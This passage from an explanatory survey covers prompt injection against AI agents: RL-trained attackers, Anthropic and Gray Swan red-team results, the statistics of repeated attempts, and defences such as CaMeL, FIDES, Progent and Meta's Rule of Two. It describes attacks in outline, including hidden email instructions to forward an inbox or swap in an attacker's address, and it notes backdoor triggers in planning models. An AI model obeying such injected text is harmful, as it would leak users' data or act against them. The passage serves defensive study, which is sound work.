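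He and colleagues suspect that PISmith's extra successes came from using a few tricks on more tasks. One trick is to claim that the user's task is already complete, and training on a thousand rewordings of that claim may fix only one weakness. PISmith and RL-Hammer both encourage variety, but they measure it by differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers found that their attacker could score well on this measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

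To check this, the researchers had a language model describe how each injection worked, then reduced the descriptions to a list of basic strategies. They scored, from 0 to 1, how well the list explained a separate set of attacks. On Qwen, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2 and PISmith's stagnated or fell as the collections of attacks grew. When the researchers instead rewarded an attacker for successes that the known strategies did not explain, the score reached about 0.6. Nobody has compared the scoring model's judgements with people's.

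Training on this more varied collection gave the lowest attack success rates in all four set-ups, between 2.5% and 20%. It was also the largest of the three collections, with 8,299 injections for Qwen, so size itself doesn't seem harmful.

Some of the low attack success rates after fine-tuning are weaker evidence of resistance than they appear. The Llama agent that the researchers fine-tuned on RL-Hammer's collection completed only 15 of 97 ordinary tasks, down from 39. An agent that completes so few of its user's tasks will probably complete few of an attacker's too.

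Ordinary reinforcement learning has a related problem. An agent that obeys an injection gets no reward, but neither does one that ignores the injection and then stops too early, so the training doesn't distinguish the two mistakes. He and colleagues therefore added a score for each token:

log [P(token | note to ignore the injection) / P(token | note to obey it)]

The method uses two notes during training only, one telling the model to ignore the injection and the other telling it to obey. A token scores highly if the model is more likely to produce it after the first note than after the second. With this scoring and a step in which the agent checks that each action serves the user's request, the agents finished slightly more ordinary tasks than the original agents had.

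Against the strongest adaptive search, the full method cut attack success from 70% to 5% on Qwen3.6-27B and from 92.5% to 10% on gpt-oss-20b. However, the attacker was a model with only 4 billion parameters and about 250 attempts per pair. The same search beat Meta-SecAlign only 12.5% of the time, while Nasr and colleagues had beaten that defence 96% of the time in their own test, so a stronger attacker might also do much better against the new method.

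### What a success rate means after many attempts

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. This formula can greatly overstate how often attackers succeed. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the developer's tests of the model, gives an example. An automated attacker called Shade, made by the security company Gray Swan, tried to hijack the model while it operated a computer through the screen. With extended thinking on and no added safeguards, the attack success rate was 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% within 200, whereas the formula gives almost 100% for 200 attempts.

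For p = 0.178 and k = 200, the formula gives a figure indistinguishable from 100%. It reaches 78.6% after only eight attempts. The explanation is that 17.8% is an average, and some scenarios resist far better than others. If there are n scenarios and scenario i has its own rate pᵢ, the expected share that fall within k attempts is

(1/n) × Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ]

For more than one attempt, this is lower than the first formula gives for the average rate, unless every scenario has the same rate.

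The card doesn't give the number of scenarios, but all its 200-attempt percentages fit a test with 14, the number in Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8. That would mean the attacker succeeded at least once in 11 scenarios and failed all 200 attempts in each of the other three. For a scenario to have a 50% chance of 200 straight failures, the attacker's success rate per attempt would have to be about 0.35%, a fiftieth of the average. The attacker may also have repeated the same bad ideas in those three scenarios, in which case the attempts were not independent.

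A firm that wants to use the model would therefore learn more from the scenarios that resemble its own product than from the average. Safeguards also look less useful when an attacker can try many times. Anthropic's safeguards cut the success rate for a single attempt almost in half, to 9.7%, but the attacker still succeeded within 200 attempts in eight of 14 scenarios (57.1%).

### Progress through 2026

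The tests have changed along with the models. In coding tasks, the Shade attacker never succeeded against Opus 4.6, even with 200 attempts per scenario. Gray Swan then trained a stronger attacker, which succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 23 of 40 coding scenarios. In July, the same attacker succeeded against Opus 5 in 13 of the 40. By September, Gray Swan had trained an even stronger attacker, which succeeded against Opus 5 in all 40.

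Newer models were not always more robust. In the computer test, 7.1% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8, compared with 0.5% against Opus 4.7. Anthropic accepted some loss of robustness so that the model would mistake harmless text for an attack less often. It had made a similar choice for Opus 4.6, when it introduced new browser safeguards. These raised one-fifteenth as many false alarms in real use as the old ones, but attacks got past them in three of 389 test scenarios, up from one.

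The next table draws on Anthropic's 2026 *System Cards* for Opus 5 (July) and Fable 5.1 (September). The Gray Swan test uses injections that people wrote in a competition and that worked on several leading models. The browser columns show how many scenarios had at least one successful attack in ten attempts. All the models had thinking switched on.

| Card | Model | Gray Swan test, success within 15 attempts | Browser, no safeguards | Browser, full safeguards |
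|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| July | Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| July | Opus 5 | 2.0% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| September | Fable 5 | 6.5% | 18 of 110 | 1 of 110 |
| September | Opus 5 | 4.8% | 7 of 110 | 0 of 110 |
| September | Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |

In each system card, the newest model did best on the Gray Swan test. But the figure for Opus 5 more than doubled between July and September, after Gray Swan added nine scenarios and about 670 attacks. Robustness in one setting is also weak evidence of robustness in another. When Mythos 5 came out in June, Anthropic reported the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark, but attacks on the model without safeguards succeeded in more than half of the browser scenarios.

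The September card also describes one safeguard weakening another. Fable 5.1 runs with classifiers that look for dangerous requests about hacking or biology, and when one blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, can answer instead. Against the strongest coding attacker, Opus 4.8 handled about 64% of the requests meant for Fable 5.1. The attacks succeeded in 57% of attempts overall, but none of the successes came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Those requests had not set off a classifier, so they may have contained the milder attacks.

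Anthropic reduced the attacker's overall success rate to 12.8% with probes, which are small detectors that use the model's internal activations to flag suspicious tool results. Even then, the attacker succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic considers this test far easier for the attacker than real life, because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios and allowed it 200 attempts at each.

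Gray Swan also found that some tests labelled "without thinking" in earlier cards had run with thinking on. In the computer test without safeguards, the July card gave Opus 5 a success rate of 0.39% without thinking, and the corrected September figure is 3.57%.

VentureBeat, covering the Opus 4.6 card, described Anthropic as the only developer publishing such numbers. OpenAI has since reported how often its attacker model, GPT-Red, beat GPT-5.1. OpenAI and Google have also described attacking their own products to harden them, in accounts cited by He and colleagues. But most of the figures that allow comparison between companies come from Gray Swan's test, as reported by Anthropic. In July, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 16.5% of the time against Muse Spark, the best model from outside Anthropic. In September, the lowest rate for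 a model from outside Anthropic was 9.2%, for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash.

The comparison isn't perfectly even. Anthropic's models ran without their injection-specific safeguards, while other companies' models ran in their public versions, with any protections those include. Models that contestants had attacked directly also tend to score worse because some of the attacks work especially well on them, so Anthropic left them out of the September results.

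### Whether browser injection is solved

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline on a test of 129 scenarios in which no attack succeeded against Opus 5 with full safeguards. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 81 of these scenarios and against Opus 5 in 11. The full safeguards combine probes on incoming text with a classifier that checks the agent's actions.

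But professional testers had developed those attacks against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic reused them on later models. The zero therefore shows that Opus 5 with safeguards resisted attacks made for an older model, but not what the same testers could do if they spent their time on Opus 5. Attacks on Opus 4.8 also had a success rate near zero on Anthropic's previous browser test, but the testers' new attacks then broke it in most scenarios without safeguards.

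A live contest would be a better test. Anthropic held one for Opus 4.8, in which people attacked unnamed models directly for a week, but it was still setting up the equivalent for Opus 5 when it released the model. The browser test is also Anthropic's own, including the scenarios and the program that decides whether an attack worked. Anthropic has published many results that make its models look bad, which is some reason to trust the favorable ones. But an outside company found the mistake about thinking, and nobody outside Anthropic has reported a similar check of the browser test.

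Finding no successful attacks in 129 scenarios can't rule out a small success rate. Even if the scenarios were a fair sample of real attacks, and attacks succeeded in 2.3% of all such scenarios, a test of this size would still find no successes about one time in 20.

A low success rate still matters when there are many targets. Anthropic argues that real attackers seldom get many attempts, since repeated attempts make detection more likely. That is true of an attack on one person, but an attacker could also send one email to a million assistants, and a success rate of one in 10,000 would hijack about 100 of them. An email provider might notice and block so many identical messages, but that protection would come from outside the model. The Decoder also notes that OpenAI had conceded the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The evidence from Opus 5 is compatible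 with that view, because it shows a much lower success rate for known attacks and leaves the rate for new ones unknown.

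## Limiting what a hijacked system can do

Training and filters are meant to stop the mailbox assistant from obeying a stranger's email. Another approach assumes that it will sometimes obey, and designs the rest of the system to limit the harm. In these designs, ordinary software applies fixed rules to the model's actions. The software doesn't have to detect an attack, but its rules also block some things the user wants.

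### Two models, only one of which reads the mail

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting the assistant into two models. A privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools, but never receives text from outsiders. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. An ordinary program called the controller runs the tools and passes material between the models.

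Suppose the office worker asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model sends the controller a command to fetch it, and the controller stores the text under a name such as VAR1. The privileged model then sends a command to summarize VAR1. The controller gives the text to the quarantined model, stores the summary as VAR2 and, on the privileged model's command, shows VAR2 to the worker. The privileged model never reads the email. If the email contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't forward anything.

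The quarantined model's output is as untrustworthy as the email, so it must never reach the privileged model as free text. Willison allowed the controller to pass the output on only after checking that it is one of a fixed set of categories.

Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and worse to use, and a single mistake that lets outside text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. It also fails if someone tricks the user into pasting hostile text into a request.

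### CaMeL and an address found in an email

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out another weakness of the dual-model pattern, which protects the choice of actions but not the details that the quarantined model supplies. If the user wants a file sent to an address in an email, the quarantined model has to find the address, and a hidden instruction could make it return the attacker's address instead.

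Their own system, CaMeL, keeps the two models but has the privileged one turn the request into a short program, as Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and tags each value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the tags record where a value came from and who may read it, and the interpreter checks them against a policy at every tool call.

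Suppose the worker asks the assistant to send the September price list to the address in Priya's last email. That email includes a forwarded message from a stranger, with hidden instructions for AI systems to give a different address. Before either model reads the email, the privileged model writes a four-step program.

| Step | Rule | What the stranger can change |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch Priya's last email | Always allowed | Nothing yet |
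| Have the quarantined model find the address | The answer must have the form of an email address | Which address it returns |
| Fetch the September price list | Always allowed | Nothing, because the worker named the file |
| Send the file to the address | Allowed only if the user's policy trusts the recipient | Nothing in the rule itself |

The address keeps the tag showing that it came from an email. At the last step, the interpreter finds that the address is not trusted, and either blocks the message or asks the worker to approve it. The stranger can't add a step that searches the inbox for passwords, because the program was complete before the system read the hidden text.

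The stranger can still cause some trouble. If the quarantined model returns another trusted address, the price list goes to the wrong person. If the worker had also let the email determine which file to send, the stranger could influence that choice too, although a policy could stop the interpreter from sending a file to anyone not tagged as a permitted reader. And if the system asks the worker about an unfamiliar address, the outcome depends on whether the worker notices that it isn't Priya's.

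Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, summarise CaMeL's published results on AgentDojo's simulated tasks. With OpenAI's o3, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. None of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* gives a lower completion rate of 67%. CaMeL's designers also found two ways to leak information from it indirectly, one of which relied on making the program fail with an error.

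### Labels that follow the data

CaMeL's fixed plan is a handicap when the next step depends on what the assistant finds. FIDES, a Microsoft system described by Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, plans one step at a time. It labels each piece of data with who may read it and whether it comes from a trusted source, and the labels carry over to anything made from that data. If Ana and Ben may read one email, and Ben and Chen may read another, then the permitted readers of a summary of both are

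{Ana, Ben} ∩ {Ben, Chen} = {Ben}

A summary of two emails is untrusted if either email is. The agent can take a consequential action, such as making a payment, only if nothing untrusted has influenced the decision. It can send data only to recipients who are permitted to read it.

Under these rules, an ordinary agent that reads one stranger's email can do little afterwards, because everything in its context now counts as untrusted. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted text in variables, as the dual-model pattern does, while leaving trusted text visible. The planning model can also have the quarantined model answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether any email asks for a meeting. A policy may let the planning model act on the answer, since a single yes or no can't carry an instruction. An attacker could still get a false meeting added to the calendar.

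Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without the rules, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the rules, none succeeded against either by the researchers' own count, which excluded cases they judged harmless or wrongly scored. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack. The last column covers tasks in Slack, a workplace messaging service.

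| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent, with rules | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with rules | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

FIDES recovered much of the task performance lost to the rules, except in travel, where the rules rarely blocked an ordinary agent and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With the stronger o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

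Separating the models gives limited protection without good policies. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that in a rerun of CaMeL with its policies switched off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on the model MiMo-v2.5. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. CaMeL's designers list the need to write and maintain these policies among its main limitations. The data also needs correct labels. Narisetty and colleagues note that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it.

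### Permission limits

A simpler design leaves the agent as it is and checks each action before it happens. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common order for the checks, in which software first blocks anything on a forbidden list, then allows anything on a safe list, and asks a person about the rest. For example, the software might block the mailbox assistant from deleting mail, always let it read mail, and ask a person before it writes to a new address.

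In Progent, a system of this kind, a language model writes the rules for each request and ordinary software enforces them. The model can change the rules during the task, so an attacker can try to influence those changes. Narisetty and colleagues wrote injections that presented the harmful action as a routine, authorised step, so that the model would permit it. They tested these on an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Standard attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it, and the new injections succeeded 2.6% of the time.

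The new injections may simply have been weak, because the disguise probably also made the agent less likely to obey them. With Progent, the share of tasks completed under attack also fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about 15 times as many calls to a model. The researchers work for a company that is building its own security tools on this approach, but they say that one attack on one small model can't establish that the approach is robust.

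### Results against attackers who adapt

Ma and colleagues ran a broader test, using AutoDojo against ten defences on five of the smaller or cheaper commercial and open models. AutoDojo rewrites an injection based on how often earlier versions worked. The table gives the range across those models for four defences. DRIFT plans the agent's tool calls in advance and uses a language model to judge any departure from the plan.

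| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63–90% | 1.8–52.4% |
| PIGuard classifier | 33–47% | 0.8–28.0% |
| DRIFT | 46–67% | 1.0–9.0% |
| Progent | 58–79% | 0.5–7.7% |
| CaMeL | 26–53% | 0–1.8% |

CaMeL gave the best protection, and rewording the email made almost no difference because CaMeL's policy depends on where a value came from, not on the wording. But it reduced the share of tasks completed by 25 to 51 percentage points, compared with seven points in its designers' test with o3. AutoDojo used weaker planning models, which probably explains part of the difference. It also left out the office tasks, so the two tests covered different work.

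Whether CaMeL's protection justifies its drawbacks depends on the model. On GPT-4o-mini, CaMeL cut the success rate of adaptive attacks from 52.4% to zero. On Claude Haiku 4.5, it cut the rate from 1.8% to 0.5%, while the share of tasks completed fell from 70% to 40%.

Task completion also falls further when tasks are more open-ended. On a second set of simulated tasks, in coding, shopping and daily life, Progent completed 6.7% with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 46.7% for an undefended agent. Ma and colleagues did not run CaMeL on these tasks, but they cite an earlier test in which it completed none. ROPE, which blocks a sensitive action if its details come from outside text, completed 43.3%, and adaptive attacks on it succeeded 2.9% of the time. Some of the same researchers designed ROPE, so an independent test would be useful.

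Other results are less favourable to these designs. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted CaMeL and Progent to agents that work through a command line, and found no clear drop in attack success in nine of ten comparisons. Its researchers say the finding applies only to their adaptations. A command line may also be an especially hard case, because one tool can do almost anything, so a rule about which tools to allow achieves little.

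An attacker can also reach the planning model through text that the system trusts. In *Think Twice Before You Act*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered the descriptions of rarely used tools, which an agent reads when deciding what to do. The attacks still often succeeded against Progent and DRIFT. FIDES would not stop them either, because its designers assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy.

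### When the user leaves the decision to a document

These designs depend on a clear statement of what the user wants, so they work poorly when a request leaves the action open. If the user asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list, Progent and DRIFT often give it only read access, which limits the harm but prevents the agent from doing the tasks. Depending on the model, adaptive attacks on such requests succeeded up to 8.3% of the time against DRIFT and up to 20.8% against Progent. These rates are rough because Ma and colleagues' main test included only four such tasks.

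Costa and colleagues found the same conflict in AgentDojo's banking tasks, many of which ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. FIDES deliberately blocks most of these tasks. CaMeL's designers consider attacks through such files beyond what their system can prevent. In the rerun without policies, the planning model responded to such a request with a program that carried out whatever the file said, which defeated the separation between the models. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that four independently built systems fail on the same few cases, and concludes that the limit comes from the approach rather than any one design.

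Even an instruction that names the action can leave out an important limit. *AgentAntibody* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to handle requests for a report. The instruction covers requests from outsiders as well as colleagues, but the user would have wanted the agent to ask before sending internal material outside the company.

Their system learns such limits from the user's corrections. Starting with nothing stored, it had let through 35.0% of attacks after the first five and 6.1% after 80. For this to work, the user has to notice some of the early failures, and by then the system may already have made a large payment.

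### Meta's rule and OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (October 2025) recommends a simpler limit. In one session, an agent should have no more than two of three powers: processing untrusted input, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating externally. An agent that needs all three should be supervised. The rule builds on Willison's three conditions for data theft, but it also covers harmful changes, such as deleting mail.

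For the mailbox assistant, this means removing one power, as with Willison's conditions. The assistant could keep the first two powers if it sent messages only to trusted recipients or after the worker had checked the draft. Meta also allows an agent's powers to change during a session. For example, an agent could search the web first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

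OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced an optional setting for organisations in February, and the company extended it to personal accounts in June. Lockdown Mode turns off features such as Agent Mode, Deep Research, file downloads and images in answers. ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. This blocks the method used in the attacks on Copilot and Grok, which hid stolen data in a web address. Administrators can still allow particular apps and actions, and attackers might be able to steal data through any that can send it outside.

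OpenAI says most users don't need the setting. The setting doesn't stop injections from reaching the model, and OpenAI warns on its help page that hidden text in a stored page or an uploaded file can still make an answer less accurate (quoted in Willison, 2026). Neither company said in its announcement how often its measure stops attacks in practice.

### Approving actions without reading them

One objection to Meta's rule is that the most useful agents need all three powers. An email assistant that can't read strangers' mail, can't see its user's files or can't send replies loses much of its purpose. Meta accepts that some uses in high demand will be hard to fit into the rule, and relies on human approval for those. But Willison predicted in 2023 that users would learn to click "OK" to everything as fast as possible.

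In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that the user's review had played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py doesn't show what code the file contains. Because the study covered only incidents, its figures can't show how often approval prevents harm.

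One option is to ask the user for approval less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Code showed 84% fewer permission prompts when the agent could act freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment with limited access to the rest of the computer. The sandbox protects the user only if it is set up correctly. Some products ask the user to approve a whole plan at once. Researchers have also proposed systems that interrupt only for risky actions, but no product had adopted one when that survey appeared in May 2026.

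Another reply is to make each approval more careful. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing whether an action can be undone, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes deliberate delays and software that flags careless approvals. But even a careful person may lack the facts needed to judge an action, because, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out, those facts may not be in the action itself. For example, an email address can look ordinary but come from a stranger's forwarded message, which should worry the worker. CaMeL's tags already record the address's source, so an approval prompt could include it.

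### Harm that these limits leave open

A hijacked model can do harm without taking any forbidden action. Costa and colleagues note that an email could make the quarantined model produce an empty summary, which FIDES would still deliver. Similarly, if the quarantined model reads a stranger's email together with the bank's security warning, the email might cause the mailbox assistant to leave out the warning. The worker would then miss it even though every tool call followed the rules.

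These designs also do not stop users from jailbreaking the model. They treat the user's messages as trusted, so an attempt to persuade the model to write something forbidden is treated as an ordinary task.

A backdoor in the planning model is a harder problem. Costa and colleagues assume that the model is trustworthy. CaMeL's planning model never reads the mail, so a trigger phrase in an email can't reach it, but a trigger in the user's request could. The model might then write a harmful program from the start, and the interpreter couldn't trace the harm to any outside text.

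Permission limits can still contain the damage if they don't depend on the model. Rules that a model writes for itself are weaker, because a backdoored model could permit its own harmful actions. Narisetty and colleagues, for example, used the same Qwen model to run the agent and to write Progent's rules.
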